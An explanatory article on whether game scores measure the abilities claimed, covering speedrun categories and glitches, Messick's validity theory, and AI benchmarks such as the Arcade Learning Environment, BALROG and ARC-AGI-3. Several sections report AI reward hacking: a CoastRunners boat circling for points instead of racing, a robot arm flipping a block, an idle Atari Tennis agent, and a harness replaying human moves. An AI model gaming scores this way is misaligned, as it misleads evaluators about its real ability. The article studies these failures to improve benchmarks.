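# When players exploit video game benchmarks: judging whether a game score shows the ability it is meant to show

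## Video games as tests of skill, for people and for machines

A video game benchmark is a game, or a set of games, whose score is used to measure how well a person or machine plays. Arcade players have competed over scores since the late 1970s, and since the 2010s researchers have also used video games to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with each other and with people. Games are useful for this because the software keeps score, so nobody has to judge whether the play was good. But the software counts only what its programmers wrote it to count, and both people and machines have raised their scores in ways the designers never intended. Such a method is called an exploit, whether or not the rules forbid it. Anyone drawing a conclusion from a high score therefore first has to find out how the player got it.

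### How a game yields a measurement

The Japanese company Taito released *Space Invaders* in 1978. The player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and fires at five rows of advancing aliens, earning extra points for hitting an occasional flying saucer. The machine displayed a "high score" at the top of the screen, a feature that soon became standard in arcade games, according to the World Video Game Hall of Fame. By 1982, a scoreboard called Twin Galaxies was publishing records from arcades across the United States, so players could compete with strangers in other towns.

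A comparison like that has five parts: a player, an interface, a scoring rule, a yardstick and a claim. The interface is everything through which the player sees the game and acts on it. The scoring rule turns events on the screen into points. The yardstick, here the standing record, gives the score something to be compared with, since 5,000 points means nothing to a person who has never seen another score. The claim is what people conclude from the comparison, for example that the record holder is the most skilled player in town. The claim can be wrong even when nothing is wrong with the other four parts. If the record holder played three hundred times and the runner-up three times, the record is genuine, but it may owe more to having coins for extra games than to skill.

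### From arcade records to unfamiliar puzzles

Speedrunners try to finish a game, or a section of one, as fast as possible rather than score points. They plan their routes in advance and often skip parts of the game using glitches, which are exploits that depend on a fault in the game's software. Online communities keep leaderboards with separate categories for different rules, and moderators review submitted runs. Tool-assisted runs, which people build frame by frame in an emulator (software that imitates a console), do not compete with live ones. On October 31, 2026, the runner Niftski finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, 0.034 seconds slower than the best tool-assisted run under the rules for live play. This time is very strong evidence that Niftski can carry out a known route almost perfectly, but weak evidence of how Niftski would do in a game for which nobody has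 worked out a route.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions, while the software records the score and detects the end of the game. Many programs that play these games use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward (here usually the change in score), and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can.

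*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a later review of how researchers were using the platform, gives three reasons for using old console games: they vary enough to require general competence, they challenge people, and an independent party made them. The last reason matters because a researcher who writes both the game and the player can easily write a game that suits the player by accident. Bellemare and colleagues also adjusted their programs on five games and then tested them on fifty held-out games, meaning games kept back until the test.

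One of the held-out games, the shooter *Zaxxon*, shows how much the claim depends on the other parts. The best learning program averaged 3,365 points. The human it was compared with, a beginner who had never used an Atari 2600, averaged 820 over five games. The program scored about four times as much, but only after 5,000 practice games of up to five minutes each, or as much as about 400 hours of play. This result supports the claim that a program can learn to outscore a novice at *Zaxxon*, but not that it learns the game faster than people do. Bellemare and colleagues offered the human figures only as a rough guide to the level of play.

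Other programs searched ahead by trying out possible futures in the emulator before choosing each move. The better of these averaged 22,610 points on *Zaxxon*. It took around 15 seconds to choose each action, while the game stood still. A human player can't stop the game to test possible moves, so this score supports a different claim from a human's score, even though the game and the scoring rule were the same.

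Matches against professional players measure a program by whether it wins rather than by points. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game *Dota 2*, both faced professionals in the late 2010s. The result of such a match is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how strong the opponents were on the day or how long they had to study how the program plays.

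Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more recently begun playing commercial games. To play, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its actions and manages its memory and tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists several successes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that supplied only images, beat the card game *Slay the Spire*, and got through the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The list reports only that the model finished these games or stages, without comparing it with human players. Old and popular games are also weaker tests because players have been writing guides to them for years, and a language model may have learned from those guides. The model's win in a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, also on OpenAI's list,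 partly addresses this concern because the game came out after the model's training data ended.

The ARC Prize Foundation built a benchmark with the same worry in mind. ARC-AGI-3, launched on March 25, 2026, consists of small puzzle games that the designers made from scratch and tried to keep unlike any existing game. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) mentions "hundreds" of games, but the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists 135, of which 25 are public and 110 are in two private sets. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. It gives no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general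 knowledge would help as little as possible.

ARC-AGI-3 takes its human baseline from people's first attempts at games they had never seen. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the ARC Prize Foundation considered only environments that at least two of them had solved completely. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number people needed. Leading models scored below 1% at launch, but by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with one of two harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

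### Construct validity and its two failures

Psychologists were studying whether a score supports the claims people make from it long before anyone tested software this way. They call the ability a test is meant to measure the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that ability. The standard account, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) by Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, argues that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The *Zaxxon* result is a good example, because the same 3,365 points are good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

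Messick described two ways for a test to go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a game meant to measure planning might have the player drive a delivery van around a town and earn points for each parcel. If the van carries only one parcel at a time, the player never has to decide which stop comes first. Someone could score perfectly and still be very bad at planning a round of ten stops, because the score covers only part of planning. ARC Prize acknowledges a similar limit in its own benchmark. Its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks, and the foundation does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

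The other failure is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. Suppose a memory game lights up a series of red and green lamps, and the player must repeat the series by pressing buttons of the same colours. A colour-blind player with an excellent memory does badly. If a software fault makes the correct button flicker just before the player must press it, a player who spots the flicker gets every series right without remembering any of them. Messick called the first effect construct-irrelevant difficulty and the second construct-irrelevant easiness. One of his examples of easiness is a musician in a sight-reading test who has already practised the piece, much like a video game player who already knows the level.

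Deciding what counts as irrelevant is, in Messick's words, "a tricky and contentious issue". In games, it depends on which ability the score is meant to show. A speedrunner who uses a glitch to skip half a game has shown little about their ability to play that half, but the skip is some of the best evidence that they know the game's workings better than almost anyone.

### Where a misleading score comes from

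Messick's categories describe what is wrong with a score, but not who caused the problem. That also matters to anyone checking a result, because problems caused by the player, the developer and the tester leave different evidence.

Sometimes the player finds an exploit. When Bellemare and colleagues tested their learning programs on Atari *Tennis*, the best result came from a simple comparison program that did nothing. Losing a point reduced the reward, and a program that didn't play lost no points. The same thing happened in *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape*. Because a *Tennis* player could delay serving indefinitely, the platform also needed a way to end a game after a set number of frames. Nobody had cheated, and the software had added up the score correctly, but a minute of watching would have shown that the top scorer wasn't playing tennis.

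In other cases the developer tailors the player to particular games or levels known beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately built an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public environments by replaying moves that people had made. Watching it play would not expose the tailoring, because the moves are those of competent people, but testing it on a new game would do so immediately. Milder tailoring can be unintentional. DISCO, one of the methods that Bellemare and colleagues tried, did reasonably well on the five games they had used for adjustment but much worse on new games, averaging 70 points on *Zaxxon*. The other methods went through the same adjustment and their scores dropped less on new games, which suggests that DISCO was more fragile, but the researchers could not have found this weakness without testing on held-out games.

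Even when the player does nothing wrong, the tester can measure or report badly. A tester might publish the best of many runs as if it were typical, or draw too strong a conclusion from five games by one beginner. Test settings also affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. The same model scored 38.3% on the same games after OpenAI changed two settings that control how it keeps its earlier reasoning and its record of past moves. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, and ARC Prize deliberately chose a plain harness so that all models would face the same conditions, but this does not settle which figure is fairer.

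As that last case shows, a score can also be too low. Exploits and tailoring mostly inflate a player's result, while awkward controls or a harness that throws away the player's notes lower it. When an AI system's score is expressed relative to a human baseline, an error in the baseline shifts the score in the opposite direction. If an AI system and a typical person playing as the designers intended both finish a level in 20 actions, they are equally efficient. But if the baseline comes from someone who found a 10-action shortcut, the AI system appears half as efficient as a person, although its play has not changed. Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel, so a score that looks plausible may still contain two errors.

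## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Whether a score is too high or too low depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, so the first step is to write that conclusion down. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which examines what people can infer from machine learning benchmarks, also recommends this step and warns that researchers often have to narrow a broad claim several times before it is precise. The wording matters in speedrunning, for example, because a record in one category can be no evidence of an ability that another category tests well.

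### One game, several records

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* is an adventure game that Nintendo released for the Nintendo 64 console in 1998. The player guides the hero, Link, through dungeons, collects items that open up new areas, and finally fights the villain Ganon. *Using Glitches for… Speedrunning?* (Reid, 2026) puts a casual playthrough at 25 to 35 hours.

The most permissive speedrunning category is any-percent (any%), which lets the player finish with any percentage of the game completed. ZeldaSpeedRuns' any% leaderboard for *Ocarina of Time* requires players to reach the screen that reads "The End", with "no additional restrictions". General rules still ban a few things, such as save states, which are snapshots of the whole game that let a player undo a mistake. The runner CountLG set the best time, 3 minutes 47 seconds, on October 11, 2024, and Reid still gave it as the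 record in February 2026.

Runners can finish this quickly because of a glitch called stale reference manipulation. When Link picks up a rock, the game stores a reference to the rock's place in memory so it can move the rock with him. Normally the reference disappears when the rock does. But if a runner locks the camera at the right moment and walks into a new area, the game deletes the rock and keeps the reference. The game then goes on writing position data to that place in memory, whatever is stored there now.

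As Reid explains, the runner has already moved in a set pattern so that the data there belongs to a hidden fairy. The glitch makes the fairy's data point to the name the runner typed at the start of the game. When the runner next changes areas, the game removes the fairy and uses values from that name to overwrite two other places in memory. One change makes the grass in Link's home village work as an exit, and the other changes the number of the current cutscene. Together they send the runner to the credits.

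Before runners began using this glitch around the start of 2020, the record was about 17 minutes. According to Kotaku Australia, that route still included two boss fights and an escape from a collapsing castle, all of which the jump to the credits removed. The 3:47 record is strong evidence that CountLG can perform a series of very exact movements from memory, but almost no evidence of skill at fighting, exploring or solving the dungeons' puzzles, because the run contains hardly any of these.

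Glitchless runs test more of that. *Submission #8036* (SwordlessLink, 2023) reproduces the current rules, which the game's runners chose by vote, and gives the best live time as 2 hours 12 minutes 14 seconds in February 2023. The rules ban particular techniques rather than particular results: "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." Link may not pass through a solid wall, but he may leave the map and skip part of the game if permitted moves get him there. A fast time therefore shows that a runner knows the map extremely well and can move and fight efficiently for over two hours, but not that the runner played the game as its designers intended.

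The meaning of "glitchless" has also changed. An older list on ZeldaSpeedRuns bans leaving the map, and its best time, from May 2017, is 3 hours 35 minutes 29 seconds. The 83-minute difference reflects a change in the rules as well as any improvement by runners.

According to *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021), the scholar Ricksand objects that such rules are arbitrary because they are decided by vote. Ricksand would instead allow any move that doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues reply that speedrunning is arbitrary anyway, and that players can disagree about what is true in a story. An arbitrary rule does little harm to measurement as long as everyone knows the rule and it doesn't change. Problems arise when people compare times set under different rules, or take "glitchless" to mean "as intended".

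Full-completion runs, or 100% runs, instead require the player to collect everything. In one such run, described by TASVideos (2026), an archive of tool-assisted runs, this means every item and piece of equipment, 36 pieces of heart, 100 golden spiders and more. The leaderboard entry *100% in 3h 44m 56s* records the best live time as of early 2025, in a version of the category that bans stale reference manipulation. That is about sixty times as long as the any% record, so the runner has to remember a far longer route and play accurately for almost four hours. But 100% runners still use many other glitches, so even this time doesn't measure ordinary play.

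Runners know that these categories test different things and keep them separate. The runner dannyb told Digital Trends' *How Zelda* that any% is the only category on the main leaderboards where players may use glitches to run their own code. The other categories ban this to preserve what made each one distinctive. ARC Prize similarly keeps separate leaderboards for different kinds of AI result.

### Ingenuity or failure

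A jump to the credits is good play in an any% run, but moderators would reject it in a glitchless run. AI researchers also have to decide whether to count an exploit as good play or reject it when a program finds one. *Specification gaming*, an essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes both views. Specification gaming means meeting the literal scoring rule without achieving what its designers wanted. In one of the essay's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

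Flipping the block is a success if the score is meant to show whether a learning algorithm can maximise whatever objective it receives, but a failure if it is meant to show whether the arm can stack blocks. Krakovna and colleagues take the first view of Atari benchmarks, where they consider it unimportant whether a program used a loophole. A game-playing program failed in the second sense when it steered its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues blame such failures on the people who specified the task, not on the algorithm.

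But their case for ingenuity has a gap, because an exploit is evidence of ingenuity only if it was hard to find. They say Atari benchmarks are meant to find out whether algorithms can solve difficult tasks, and a loophole can make a difficult task easy. In Atari *Tennis*, for example, the program that did nothing showed no ingenuity, yet it outscored programs that had learned to play.

They also point out that a strong algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one misses. Years of scores with no apparent exploits therefore don't prove that a scoring rule is sound, because perhaps no player was good enough to exploit it. When a new system scores far above the old ones, someone has to watch it play before concluding that it is better at the intended task.

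Some surprising solutions are good ones. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped block on a single spectrum, and admit that they have no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. Writing down in advance what a score is meant to show can at least answer the question for one test. AlphaGo won by legal moves, as its developers intended. The Lego researchers wanted one block on top of another, but their reward didn't require it.

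### Does finding a glitch take problem-solving?

Someone who finds a glitch may have worked out how the game behaves, or may just have tried enough things. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) classifies 237 glitches in four Mario games and describes glitch hunters doing both. Some take a game's code apart to see how it works. Others try to recreate accidents that players have reported, or repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. In *The Wind Waker*, another Zelda game, players suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier before someone did it by accident, and it took more years before anyone could do it again.

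*Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes* (Scott, 2024) describes a discovery in *Ocarina of Time* that took luck, analysis and skilled play, supplied by different people. In 2017 the game crashed at one spot on a bridge while dannyb was experimenting with a glitch that duplicates parts of a room. Nobody could explain the crash until 2024, when a glitch hunter called Natalyahasdied worked out that the duplicated objects were corrupting the game's memory. Another glitch hunter, MrCheeze, identified the numbers that the game uses for its exits. dannyb used these findings to open a way through the floor to Ganon's castle. By late February 2024 a runner called TKC had finished in 10 minutes 52.85 seconds with the new route, in a category that bans stale reference manipulation. The best time with the old route was 12 minutes 57 seconds.

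The crash shows little except that dannyb was trying unusual things. The explanation is much better evidence of problem-solving, because the glitch hunters reasoned from a symptom to its cause and then used the cause to produce an effect runners wanted. TKC's time isn't evidence of either experimentation or problem-solving, since a runner can learn a route without having helped discover it.

Finding a glitch, then, shows only search unless there is evidence of how the player found it. Search and problem-solving overlap, because people who understand a problem still try things, but they need fewer tries and can often predict what will happen. A tester can therefore count the attempts, ask for a prediction before the next one, and see whether the player can find a related fault elsewhere. Forward and colleagues' classification is useful for finding related faults. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario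 can restart a level still climbing a vine that is no longer there, and in *Super Mario Bros. 3* he can get off a boat and walk on the sea. They attribute both glitches to code that fails to clear out old information. A player who understood the vine glitch and then looked for something similar in the later game would have shown more than a player who found both by chance.

Forward and colleagues compare the techniques of speedrunners with those of people who attack computer systems, so a record of finding glitches might show a talent for finding software flaws. That claim falls between "can search" and "can solve problems in general", and it would still need testing on other software. As *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains, a result can support several limited conclusions without supporting the chain that someone builds from them. A player who found a flaw in a Mario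 game might not be able to find one in a bank's website, and finding one there wouldn't show that the player could plan a budget.

### How often AI benchmarks leave the claim vague

Speedrunners debate their rules and publish them, but benchmark developers are often less careful about saying what they want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks selected from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how it did so, and what its developers concluded.

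More than a fifth of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure. Of those that did, 47.8% gave a definition that other researchers would dispute or tried to define something that has no clear definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The exact percentages are uncertain because one expert did the main reading of most papers, and when a second expert reviewed 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

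Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability, test only that ability, choose a representative sample of tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any material they reuse. They should also prepare for the possibility that a model has already seen the tasks, compare models with proper statistics, study the errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid. Where people can't agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Speedrunners similarly list banned techniques.

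Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning", partly because a model also has to understand the text. The difficulty comes only from the wider claim, since the questions and scores are the same in both cases.

An exact score can make a vague claim look more precise than it is. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an AI agent that scores 82% on a benchmark. That score doesn't mean the agent has 82% of the intended ability, because someone first has to show that the scoring rule captures that ability.

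### Writing the claim for *Ocarina of Time*

Someone might want to use glitchless times to show that a player is good at planning. This is reasonable, because the game involves planning problems. As SwordlessLink explains, the player needs the bow from the Forest Temple to finish the game. Reaching the bow means pushing large blocks, which Link can't do without a strength upgrade. The fastest upgrade to collect is in the Spirit Temple, so the best route visits that temple first.

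Yet a fast time doesn't show that the player worked any of this out. Groß and colleagues describe an extreme case from another game, *The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind*. A developer named Iškovs wrote a program to plan a route for one category. When Groß and colleagues were writing, the only run on that category's leaderboard came from a player who had learned the route from Iškovs's work.

A better claim has to separate planning from remembering and from fast fingers. One way is to shuffle the locations of the game's items, as some runners already do for races, and to score the plan instead of the play. The full statement could look like this:

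| Part of the claim | What the tester writes down |
| --- | --- |
| Ability | The player can find a fast order for objectives that depend on one another. |
| Conditions | The player knows the game well and plans routes for twenty shuffled versions, with a full list of item locations and one hour for each. The tester works out how long each plan would take, using the same travel and fighting times for everyone. |
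| Permitted means | The plan may use any technique on the current glitchless list. The player may take notes but may not use route-planning software or get help from other people. |
| Result that would count against the claim | On average, the player's plans are no faster than those from a simple rule: always go to the nearest objective that is open. |

The last row matters most because without it, almost any result could count as a success. The nearest-objective rule doesn't look ahead, so a player who can't beat it has given no evidence of planning, even if their finishing times are fast.

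Even a player who easily beats the shuffled routes in *Ocarina of Time* might do so because they know the game unusually well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. If players who do well on the shuffled routes also plan well in unrelated games, the claim about planning becomes stronger. If their scores instead rise with the hours they have spent playing *Ocarina of Time*, the tester should narrow the claim to that game.

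## Checking whether points can be earned without progress

Once a tester has written down what a score should show, they can examine the scoring rule. The main danger is a loop, which is a way of earning points that a player can repeat indefinitely without getting closer to the goal. A tester can look for loops before anyone plays by listing every event that adds points and crossing out those that can happen only once. For each remaining event, the tester works out how many points per minute a player would earn by repeating it and compares that with playing as intended. If repeating one event earns points faster, the players who repeat it will eventually get the highest scores.

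### Waiting for saucers in *Asteroids*

*Asteroids*, which Atari released in 1979, puts a small spaceship in a field of drifting rocks. A shot splits a large rock into two medium ones, splits a medium rock into two small ones, and destroys a small rock. Once the screen is clear, a new wave arrives. The designer, Ed Logg, noticed that some colleagues who tried the game avoided the rocks instead of shooting them. According to Arcade Blogger's *Atari Asteroids*, he added flying saucers to make such players move. The large saucer fires at random, while the small one aims at the ship.

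At first the small saucer fired straight at the ship as soon as it appeared. Players in field tests found this unfair, so Logg made its first shot miss. This gave a waiting player time to shoot the saucer down, which made a tactic called lurking possible. The player shoots all the rocks but one, and no new wave arrives while that rock survives. The player then waits on an almost empty screen and shoots each saucer as it appears.

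This works because a small saucer earns far more points per hit than rocks do. *Asteroids Disassembly* (McFadden, 2021) lists 20 points for a large rock, 50 for a medium one and 100 for a small one. Destroying one large rock and all its pieces therefore earns 20 + 2 × 50 + 4 × 100 = 520 points and takes seven hits. The first wave has four large rocks, so clearing it earns 2,080 points for 28 hits. A small saucer earns 1,000 points for a single hit, according to Arcade Blogger, or 990 according to McFadden.

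So three small saucers are worth more than the whole first wave. Later waves grow to as many as 11 large rocks, but clearing a wave that size takes 77 hits and earns only 5,720 points, less than six small saucers. A tester would have to time how often the saucers come to finish the comparison. McFadden notes that small saucers become more frequent as the game goes on and more accurate after 35,000 points, so lurking becomes more profitable but also more dangerous.

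A high score from lurking is evidence of good aim and a lot of patience, but not of the ability to survive on a crowded screen. The counter also returns to zero after 99,990 points, so someone who has shot down about a hundred small saucers can end up with the same displayed score as a beginner.

Atari changed the saucers in the sequel, *Asteroids Deluxe*, to make hunting them harder. Logg has since said the small saucer's behaviour is one of two things he would change in the original. His decisions were reasonable when he made them. He added the saucers to discourage waiting, and he made their first shot miss to be fair. Together, these decisions turned the penalty for waiting into the target worth the most points. Testers therefore need to repeat the calculation whenever designers change an enemy that is worth points, even if the points stay the same.

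### The boat that didn't finish its race

A reinforcement learning program can fall into a loop without searching for one, because it does more of whatever has earned points before. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (2016), describes the OpenAI experiment that produced the circling boat discussed by Krakovna and colleagues. The game, *CoastRunners*, is a boat race, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. The researchers assumed that a program trained to earn as many points as possible would also learn to race.

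Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after the boat knocked them over. It steered the boat in a wide circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

If a benchmark had set the human average to 100%, this program would have scored 120%. Anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the program raced better than people. A second column showing whether the boat finished and how long it took would have prevented that mistake.

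A better reward would depend on the boat's position along the course. Suppose the boat gains 10 points when it passes a buoy in the right direction and loses 10 when it passes one in the wrong direction. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing overall, no matter how many times it circles. This removes the reward for looping, but the designers still have to decide what else matters, such as whether a boat may ram its rivals.

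### Puddings and progress in *NetHack*

*NetHack* is a dungeon game with a much longer route to its goal. The player must go down through more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, and return to the surface. The game generates new levels each time, and death is permanent. The score rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold, among other things. Since a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of moves, a player has plenty of time to earn points without getting closer to the goal.

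One of those ways, pudding farming, depended on monsters called brown and black puddings, which split in two when a player hits them with an iron weapon. As NetHackWiki's *Division* explains, each new pudding has half the original's current health but the same maximum health. A pudding with 40 out of 40 health points becomes two with about 20 out of 40 each, and once they heal, both are as strong as the first, so the supply was endless. Gremlins also divide, but their maximum health halves each time, from 40 to 20 to 10, so they get weaker with each split.

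Pudding farmers used a badly corroded weapon that did only one point of damage, so they could split puddings without killing them too soon. They then killed the extra puddings for the items and corpses they left. According to NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming*, experts could fill whole levels with puddings and collect several hundred pages of items, and some players automated the work. Some of the items made the player stronger, which helped with winning, but the player could also keep scoring by killing puddings without ever exploring another level.

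The developers made pudding farming impractical in version 3.6.0, in which puddings no longer leave corpses, but players still find other exploits. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) describes reaching the top of the *NetHack* 5.0 leaderboard by using a bug to duplicate items.

BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on six games, does not use the in-game score. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues explain in *BALROG* (2024) that people who win *NetHack* finish with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. Scores that vary this much among winners are a poor guide to how close a losing player came to winning.

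Paglieri and colleagues built a replacement from records of human games. They calculated what percentage of the people who reached each dungeon level went on to win, and did the same for each experience level, which rises as the player's character grows stronger. An AI agent's score is the higher of the percentages for its deepest dungeon level and its highest experience level. The starting point counts as 0% and a win as 100%. For example, if 3% of the people who reached dungeon level 8 went on to win, and 5% of those who reached experience level 9 did, an agent that reached both would score 5%.

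Repetition earns much less under this measure. Going back to an old level adds nothing, and killing another monster helps only if it raises the experience level, which stops at 30, as Epoch AI's *BALROG* notes. But the measure can still overstate an agent's chance of winning, because the score is based on how often people who reached the same depth went on to win. Those people have usually collected good equipment on the way down, while a program that only runs for the stairs can reach the same level and die a few moves later. A score of 20% therefore means that people who got that far won about one game in five, but the program's own chance of winning may be much lower.

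The choice of measure also changes how large an improvement looks. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on *NetHack* with two sets of controls. One set required a model to choose every small action itself, and the other let it call ready-made routines for tasks such as exploring or fighting. With the routines, the average game score was 3.8 times as high, BALROG's measure was 2.9 times as high and the depth reached was 2.4 times as great.

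The game score can still be useful in training, because a program learns faster from frequent rewards than from a single reward for winning. When Cupiał and colleagues trained two smaller models, they rewarded increases in the game score but also measured how deep the models went. This is sensible because depth shows whether a model has learned to make progress or only to collect points.

Language models have improved greatly at *NetHack* since 2024. The best model Paglieri and colleagues tested that year, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.6% on their measure. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best single game released on the BALROG leaderboard, played by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.61%. They reached 25.66% in one game by giving GPT-5.6 a complete, searchable log of what had happened. When the model played five games in a row in the same dungeon and kept its log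 throughout, its best result was 40.8%.

In the five-game test, the best game in each series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. These averages include only the best games, so comparing them directly with the 2024 average would be a mistake. None of these games ended in a win, which would have scored 100%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 charges for every move

ARC-AGI-3 goes further than BALROG in guarding against loops. A player earns nothing until it finishes a level, and every extra move lowers the score for that level. The scoring rule is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). In the formula, *a* is the AI system's number of actions on a level and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median count among first-time players who finished it:

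level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system scores 100% on a level if it matches the human baseline, 25% if it takes twice as many actions, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. It scores zero on a level it doesn't finish, so the *CoastRunners* boat would have earned nothing by circling.

The score for a whole game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. Early levels count for less because they serve as tutorials and a player can sometimes finish one by luck. In the public game ls20, a program that chooses its moves at random has a 1 in 355 chance of finishing the first level. The designers also ran random play for a million steps to check that it didn't finish any level after the tutorial. Testers of other games can easily copy this check. They should also try a player that does nothing, which would have exposed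 the problem with Atari *Tennis*.

Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels of a five-level game (the real games have at least six) and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Each finished level scores 0.25, so the weighted total is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 2.5. The weights for all five levels add up to 15, so the agent's score for the game is 2.5/15, or about 17%.

The cap of 1.15 on a level's score limits how much an agent can gain from a shortcut. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level with a human baseline of 20 actions that an AI system finishes in 2 by using an exploit. The ratio of 10 is squared to give 100, so without the cap the level would score 10,000%. Suppose this is level 3 of five, with a weight of 3, and the agent finishes the other levels with twice the human number of actions. Those four levels contribute 0.25 × 12 = 3 to the weighted total.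 Without the cap, level 3 would add 300, and the game score would be 303/15, or 2,020%. With the cap, it adds 3.45, and the game score is 43%.

With the exploit, the agent scored only slightly more than the 40% it would have earned by matching the human baseline on level 3 through ordinary play. At its usual pace, it would have scored 25%. The cap keeps one exploit from dominating the score, but the agent still gains points by using it.

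A second cap applies to the whole game. An agent that finishes all but the hardest of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, even if it scores 115% on the other four. Without this cap it would get 76.7%, so very fast play on the easier levels would partly make up for failing the hardest one.

The technical paper is inconsistent about the first cap. Its printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of about 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation also gives a maximum of 1.15. Fox and colleagues, who used the official scoring software, write the formula with the cap after the squaring. The maximum is therefore 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

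The scoring rule has changed, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Squaring and level weights were added on March 9, 2026, about two weeks before the launch, according to the changelog of *arc agi* (2026), the official software for running the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14 the level cap rose from 100% to 115% and the human baseline moved from the second-best player to the median. When Fox and colleagues rescored one published result with the current software, the score for the same moves rose from 36.1% to 39.0%.

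ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the April changes. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a baseline set by the second-best player was too strict. Second, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still not score 100% overall.

The higher cap solves the second problem, but it also makes a perfect score weaker evidence of ability. An agent can now get 100% for a game while falling short of the median player on a level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as meaning that an AI system matched or beat the median player on every level. For example, an agent that scores 115% on the first four of five levels can take 59 actions on a final level with a baseline of 50 and still get 100%.

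RHAE also counts only moves in the game, so planning doesn't lower the score. In one public game, the system built by Fox and colleagues wrote its own simulation of the rules and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves before playing them. People may also think for as long as they like, but they can't test thousands of routes in their heads. A high RHAE score therefore shows that a system needed few moves, but not how much computing it used to choose them.

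### Does squaring hide partial success?

Critics have objected that squaring hides partial success. The agent in the first example finished 80% of the levels, but its score is about 17%, and a reader could easily take this to mean that it failed most of the game. Four scoring rules give very different results for exactly the same play:

| Scoring rule | Agent's score |
| --- | --- |
| Share of levels finished | 80% |
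| Share of levels finished, with later levels weighted more | 66.7% |
| The same weights, multiplied by the plain ratio *h* / *a* | 33.3% |
| The same weights, multiplied by the squared ratio (RHAE) | 16.7% |

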